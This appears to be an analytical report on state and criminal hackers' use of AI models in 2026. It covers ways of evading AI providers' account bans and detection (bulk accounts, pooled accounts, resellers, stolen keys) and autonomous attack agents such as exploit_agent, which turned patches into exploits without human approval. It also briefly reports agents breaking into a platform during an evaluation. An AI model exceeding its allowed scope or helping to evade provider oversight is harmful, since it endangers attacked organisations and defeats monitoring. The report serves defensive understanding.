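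The report's examples of research are also familiar. Hackers asked models to identify who worked in the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies, and which outside firms those companies dealt with. One hacker tried to find out the exact make and model of a prominent target's computer, and asked for photographs of the person using it. These requests are unusually thorough and could help someone prepare an exploit for that computer, but they are still research on a single person.

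GTIG also described PROMPTSPY, an Android program that lets Gemini operate a victim's phone. The program sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen along with a goal, and Gemini's reply tells it where to tap or swipe. This is more autonomous than asking a chatbot for advice, but GTIG did not link the program to a state or say how many phones it had infected. (The Decoder presents it as an example of Russian-linked malware, which GTIG did not.)

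"Industrial-scale" best fits the way hackers get access to models, which GTIG again described in similar words, though it gave no totals. The phrase may reflect Google's unpublished records, but the published cases suggest only that a few groups had begun to automate parts of their work, while most hackers were still asking questions. In May, GTIG did not repeat its February statement that it had seen no breakthrough among state hackers, but it did not announce one either.

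### Keeping access after a ban

Google had disabled the accounts of the groups described in its February report, but by May some groups had ways to limit the effect of losing an account.

State hackers can register accounts in bulk. GTIG saw UNC6201, a group linked to China, try to use a public program that automatically opens premium accounts with AI companies and then cancels them. This could give a group a steady supply of cheap accounts, so that losing any one of them would matter little.

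Hackers can also pool accounts. UNC5673, another group linked to China, overlaps with Temp.HEX and has mostly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia. It used public software to combine accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models behind a single connection. If Google closes one account, the group can keep working through the others. Each account also carries only a fraction of the group's requests, so an analyst who looks at one account may see only a few ordinary questions about code.

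Hackers can also buy access from someone else. OpenAI does not offer direct access from China, Russia or Iran, and a resale market has grown up around such restrictions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that sell access to commercial models, 15 of them run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves. The researchers found the services through the code behind academic papers, so the known customers are scientists, not state hackers. But a hacker who used the same service would be hidden among them, because the AI company would see the reseller's account and servers instead of the hacker's.

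*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 public software projects that turn free chatbot access into a service for other programs. Gemini was among the most common sources of that access. Developers had created 93% of the projects in 2026, although a search would miss older projects that have since disappeared. About a fifth of the routes to a model could choose or switch between accounts. Of the 62 AI services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 explicitly banned at least one of the practices involved.

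Stolen keys can also provide access to AI models. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP put password-stealing code into LiteLLM, a widely used program for connecting software to AI models. GTIG warned that this could expose many organisations' keys to AI services. Anyone using a stolen key would look like a paying customer, at least until the real customer noticed the charges.

#### What this means for closing accounts

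These methods help hackers evade the ban and also make them harder for Google to detect. When hackers use a reseller, GTIG can't match their servers to a Gemini account as it usually does. A relay network like the one APT27 seems to have been building could hide their connection even if they used their own accounts. The NCSC notes that hackers already use such networks to research victims and techniques without revealing who they are. If more groups hide their use of chatbots this way, Google will find fewer of them, so a fall in known cases could mean that hackers were hiding better.

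Indirect access has drawbacks for the hackers, however. A reseller may be able to read everything that passes through its service, so a group that pasted in a faulty script could reveal its control server to the reseller, as TEMP.Zagros revealed one to Google. Resellers may also supply a different model from the one they advertise. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 connections from three resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. The models sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the real one. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. A patient spying team would probably rather manage its own accounts, which takes more work but gives it more control.

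AI companies can also look for the pools and resellers by analysing network data for signs of the software that combines accounts, as GTIG recommends. That could let a company close many related accounts at once, but it would also cut off students and programmers who use the same services to save money.

Finding a hacker's account may be most useful when it leads Google to the rest of the operation. In February, Google and its partners shut down UNC2814's cloud projects and known servers, took control of web domains it had used, notified victims and published technical traces that other organisations could search for. Google also cut off the group's access to Google Sheets, which it had been using to send commands to its malware. The group might be able to open a new Gemini account in a few minutes. GTIG expected it to work hard to rebuild its operation, but thought that it would not easily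 recover a network of victims that had taken years to assemble.

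## September to November 2026: AI agents in live attacks

Two updates from the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), *From Prompting to Autonomy* (8 September 2026) and *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (16 November), describe AI agents used in real attacks. In May, GTIG had reported agents scouting two Asian companies, but no break-in. The most striking new cases involve criminals or hackers whom GTIG could not identify, and GTIG gives less evidence about state groups.

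Both updates used evidence beyond Gemini's prompt records. CyberInsider reports that the September update drew on activity that Google's defences had detected, and GTIG found its main November case on a server that the hackers had left exposed.

### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and stole thousands of account passwords and keys. Mandiant suspected the attacker was a criminal who wanted money. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker assembled a team of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in less than six hours.

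The instructions served as playbooks for scanning targets and collecting credentials. The agents handled errors and changed the internet addresses they used without an operator's help. Ordinary scripts can change addresses too, but they usually stop when something unexpected happens. An agent can investigate a failed scan and continue without waiting for a person.

The attacker got into the cloud infrastructure before assembling the agents, so AI had no reported part in the initial break-in. The playbooks were also ready in advance, and the six hours may not include the time it took to write them. But an attacker can reuse good playbooks on the next victim.

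ITPro quotes Google's prediction that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". The prediction makes sense for credential theft, because a stolen password is useful only until its owner changes it.

GTIG did not count the campaign as fully autonomous. It wrote in the same September update that it had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

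### What the state groups were doing

APT42 kept using language models, including Gemini, for research and phishing. *Google*, a Ynetnews article on the Iranian findings, reports that the group had also begun using them to help develop attack infrastructure. To get around advanced corporate defences, it was experimenting with reverse-engineering software licensing systems, which check that a customer has paid.

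The connection between licences and defences isn't obvious, but the hackers may have wanted to run an expensive security product without registering with its maker, to test their malware against it in private. This work is technically harder than the Google Maps program and SIM card system that APT42 worked on in late 2025. It is still preparation, though, with people apparently directing the model, and an experiment may not have produced anything usable.

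The evidence on Chinese groups has more to do with agents. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that suspected Chinese espionage groups were among those experimenting with publicly available agent tools. GTIG also found evidence that one China-linked group was building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage.

A spying team needs to stay hidden, so it has good reason to build its own framework. Defenders can study a public tool and learn to recognise the traces it leaves. The hackers in the campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 had also built a private framework, around Claude. But GTIG's evidence about the newer framework is about how it was built, and GTIG used the word "likely" when describing its purpose.

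*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that North Korean hackers were also using AI to try to develop malware and compromise computer systems. Riley mentions fake recruiter profiles from a suspected North Korean group, the same disguise UNC2970 has long used.

A commercial contractor was using the Gemini API to help build a propaganda platform designed to run more than 100,000 social media accounts on large sets of remotely controlled phones. If it worked, one customer could post on a scale that would otherwise take a large staff, but producing more material doesn't guarantee an audience, as DRAGONBRIDGE's AI-generated presenters showed.

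### Turning a security fix into an attack

The hackers behind the main November case used a system called exploit_agent, which takes advantage of what software fixes, or patches, reveal. When a software maker releases a patch, anyone can compare the new code with the old to find where the old version was vulnerable.

Suppose a newspaper runs its website on a popular publishing program. On Monday, the program's maker releases an update that adds a check on the files readers upload. Hackers can tell from this check that older versions accept files they shouldn't. The newspaper's only technician installs updates on Fridays, so the website is safe if hackers need two weeks to turn the change into a working attack, but open to them from Tuesday to Friday if they need one day.

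Hackers have long compared patches by hand, but exploit_agent did so continuously for popular web applications. Several AI agents worked in sequence to identify the probable flaw, then write and run an exploit for it.

An n-day is a flaw that is already public, unlike a zero-day. Riley reports GTIG's view that hackers may find it more efficient to point models at n-days, because there is a limited amount of material to analyze. A model examining a patch starts with the few lines that were changed to fix the flaw, whereas a model looking for a zero-day may have to read an entire program that might not contain a serious flaw.

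The system used several models, some from outside AI companies and others running on the hackers' own machines, according to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026). Otto does not name any of them, so the case doesn't show whether the hackers used Gemini. Using a mix of models would have protected the hackers, since no single AI company would have received all the requests, and the local models might have kept the system running if a company closed an account.

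One of the Russian-language comments on which GTIG based its attribution described the keys for the AI services as being for an "exploit_agent pilot", which suggests a trial. Another was a request for the user to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". That sounds like a coding assistant's note to its user, so a model may have written it.

#### Did it break into anything?

Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at GTIG, told Information Age that this was the first case GTIG had identified of hackers automating the whole process of breaking into organisations, from finding a flaw to exploiting it. The server also held data stolen from victims, many of them apparently French media, entertainment and education websites.

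But the same server held scripts for guessing passwords and installing web shells, so some of the stolen data could have come from break-ins that did not involve exploit_agent. Matthews notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, spoke of an "attempted break-in", which was more careful than most of the headlines.

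exploit_agent was the first AI system that GTIG had seen hackers use to attack someone without a person guiding each step, but it was not the first to carry out such an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform, during an evaluation, with no hacker directing them.

### Stage 5 and the human operator

Google published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) alongside the November update. Mancini's article for The Hill, *Google* (2026), quotes Google's statement that hackers' AI systems now scan updates, find the flaw and build an attack, "all without human involvement". It also reports that GTIG placed the threat at Stage 5, at which AI models carry out "multiple attack lifecycle stages" with at least one human operator involved.

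Mancini does not define the lower stages. Markovic reproduces a Google chart labelled "LLM maturity timeline", which is probably the same scale. The definition of Stage 5 suggests that the lower stages use AI in less of the attack and that a higher stage could exist for attacks with no operator, but both are guesses.

The two statements are compatible because they describe different parts of the work. The Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in its own update that hackers had automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" without a human in the loop, which covers the steps from reading a patch to running an exploit. Someone still had to install the system, connect the models and enter the keys. Someone presumably also decided which software to watch. The concentration on French websites looks like a person's choice too, though it could reflect where the vulnerable software was common.

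It's less clear whether the scripts for exploring a network and installing web shells after a break-in ran automatically or a person started them. Otto writes that no human was in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion", which goes further than either GTIG's sentence or Vanderlee's description. exploit_agent seems to have been autonomous in that it could break in without a person present, though someone still chose the targets and would return for the results.

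The statements are also consistent if GTIG assigned Stage 5 to the threat as a whole, including all the attacks in which people and agents worked together, rather than to exploit_agent in particular.

Even on the narrower reading, exploit_agent moved from scanning to breaking in without anyone's approval, whereas a person had approved each such move in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed. A person who must approve every break-in limits how many can happen in a night, and can call off one that looks like a trap or a mistake. Without that person, the main limits are computing power and the number of vulnerable sites.

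### Security testers' tools in hackers' hands

Hackers also used ready-made agent frameworks that, like Hexstrike, are meant for security testers. These frameworks can find and exploit simple flaws and adjust their approach based on the target's responses.

GTIG saw one hacker use a framework called CAIRN during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. From late August to early October 2026, another hacker used a customised platform based on PentAGI to look for flaws in the systems of a wide range of organisations in Asia. Neither Matthews nor Otto names the hackers or the AI models they used. The aerospace target suggests spying but, like UNC6418's interest in Ukraine, is weak evidence that a state was involved.

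A third framework, ARTEX, attracted the most attention. On 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised organisations on handling intrusions that use it and similar tools. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Such a broad range of targets suggests either many unrelated users or a few who attacked whatever was vulnerable.

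Other hackers probably used models against PaperCut, print management software made by an Australian company. In late August, attackers exploited two zero-day flaws in it together. Once the flaws were public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits in less than a day. Four days after disclosure, hackers began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, believes these hackers used models to build their exploits. Information Age reports that they also used models to test known flaws and compile lists of targets. In one case, the intruders gained domain administrator privileges within minutes, which usually means control of a company's whole Windows network.

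The table compares the main cases from both updates, based on the press accounts.

| Case | Who was responsible | Model | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-hour campaign | Suspected criminals | An AI coding chatbot | Built and ran the credential theft | Made the first break-in; supplied instructions |
| APT42 | Iranian state group | Several, including Gemini | Helped with infrastructure and reverse engineering | Apparently directed the work |
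| Private framework | China-linked group | Not named | Not reported | Were building it |
| exploit_agent | Russian speakers, no state named | Several, some run locally | Found flaws in patches, wrote exploits and ran them | Set it up; perhaps worked in networks afterwards |
| CAIRN | Not named | Not named | Individual steps of an intrusion | Not reported |
| PentAGI | Not named | Not named | Scanned for flaws | Customised the platform |
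| PaperCut campaign | Not named | Not named | Probably built exploits; listed targets | Not reported |

An agent reportedly attacked a target in every case except the two that involve identified state groups. State hackers may be behind some of the unattributed cases. But the known pattern fits a suggestion GTIG's John Hultquist made in February, that spies might avoid automation that made them easier to catch. GTIG wrote in November that the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", because an agent left to itself tries many things and leaves a trail of failed attempts. That trail probably matters more to a spy than to a criminal who finishes in six hours.

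### Known methods at greater speed

Hultquist said in November that attackers were mostly exploiting known, unfixed flaws with "much greater speed and scale", rather than using "groundbreaking methods".

The PaperCut case illustrates this. Attackers routinely exploit published flaws in business software, and a company that installed the fix on the first day would probably have escaped the later campaign. But the time a company could safely wait before installing a fix had shrunk.

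Figures on software flaws are consistent with the same account but are weaker evidence of its cause. By GTIG's count, hackers exploited an average of eight zero-days a month in 2025, 11 a month earlier in 2026, and 22 in August. August may have been unusual, and a single attack can add more than one zero-day to the count, since the two PaperCut flaws are presumably among the 22. The totals also don't show how many of the exploits involved AI. GTIG also found that both published flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August, which is harder to attribute to one unusual month.

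After the maintainers of PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. They still waste defenders' time, because defenders have to test an exploit before they know it is harmless. The failures also suggest that systems like exploit_agent fail often. An automated attacker can tolerate this more easily than a human one, since it can discard nine bad exploits and use the tenth.

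The attempts still cost money, because agents that run for hours use far more computing than a few questions to a chatbot. Some hackers broke into companies' cloud accounts and ran AI there at the companies' expense, which gave them little reason to limit their use. Matthews reports that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and that the total reached $1 million in the worst cases.

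Google also had a commercial interest here. Its announcement promoted AI Threat Defense, a set of products for finding and fixing flaws automatically, and Hultquist argued that defenders would have to use agents too "or we risk falling behind". His argument is reasonable when attackers need a day or less. But the broadest claim about the absence of humans comes from that announcement, and GTIG's analysts made a narrower one.

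### What a count of techniques misses

Anthropic studied accounts it had banned for malicious hacking and reached a similar view of what had changed. Its researchers matched the users' actions to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.

But the group behind the November 2025 campaign had the maximum risk score despite using only about as many techniques as medium-risk users. According to Anthropic, the group stood out for its scaffolding, the software around the model that let Claude link one step of an attack to the next. Anthropic expects scaffolding to become the main difference between dangerous users and the rest.

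If ten people took a month to break into a company using 30 techniques, and an agent broke into a similar company overnight using the same 30, the two attacks would have identical entries in the ATT&CK catalogue. Anthropic points out that ATT&CK has no entries for an AI system that runs a sequence of attack stages, decides for itself where to go next inside a network, or carries out an attack without human direction.

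In 2024 and 2025, GTIG's best evidence that AI had not transformed hacking was that it saw no new techniques. That evidence was sound, but a group could use existing techniques whether it was asking a chatbot about error messages or letting agents run the attack. In November 2026, GTIG wrote that the mechanics of the intrusions had not changed, while announcing that hackers had crossed a threshold.

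Groups that work through agents get a higher risk score partly because Anthropic had already decided that agents are riskier, though, so the score isn't independent proof that they are. Anthropic awards up to 35 of the 100 points for how far the model and the way it is used could enable harm, and use through agentic coding tools such as Claude Code is among the highest-scoring. The example of the ten people and the agent is the better argument because it doesn't depend on the score.

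Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a "Russian-aligned" espionage campaign that is closer to state hacking than exploit_agent is. The hackers used Claude, so Google could not have found their prompts in its own records.

### The February judgement nine months later

In February, GTIG wrote that in the last three months of 2025 it had not seen state hackers or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". An unattributed system that appeared in the autumn of 2026 can't disprove that.

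The judgement is nonetheless out of date. In February, GTIG described state groups' interest in agents but gave few examples. By November, suspected Chinese spies were trying out agent frameworks, and a China-linked group was building one. Hackers could by then hand over more of an attack to agents than the February report suggests.

GTIG's standard is less clear. Vanderlee told Information Age in November that the gain in speed and scale "fundamentally alters traditional intrusion dynamics". This is very close to the wording of the February test, but in February GTIG had treated faster work as a productivity gain. The gain may have become large enough to justify a different label, as can happen when defenders have a day instead of a month. Or GTIG may have begun to count something it had not counted before. Both explanations remain possible because GTIG had never published a measurable test.

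In the campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, a Chinese state group had Claude carry out several phases of the attack under human supervision, which matches The Hill's description of Stage 5. By that definition, state hackers had reached Stage 5 five months before GTIG wrote that it had seen no breakthrough. GTIG may apply further conditions, or it may rate only what its own analysts have observed. Otherwise, the threshold in the November title marks when GTIG saw such attacks, which had begun earlier.

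The British forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 has held up better. exploit_agent automated the process from patch to exploit, but it targeted published flaws and its server was open to investigators, so it's hard to call it advanced. Costello likewise thought that well-resourced states kept an "edge" in long, sophisticated operations, while AI made it cheaper for small criminal groups to do work that had required a specialist.

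GTIG expects the frameworks to become stealthier as the models improve, and to need fewer people. For state groups, the stealth may matter more, because they can already pay for people and have good reason to keep noisy agents out of networks where they hope to stay.
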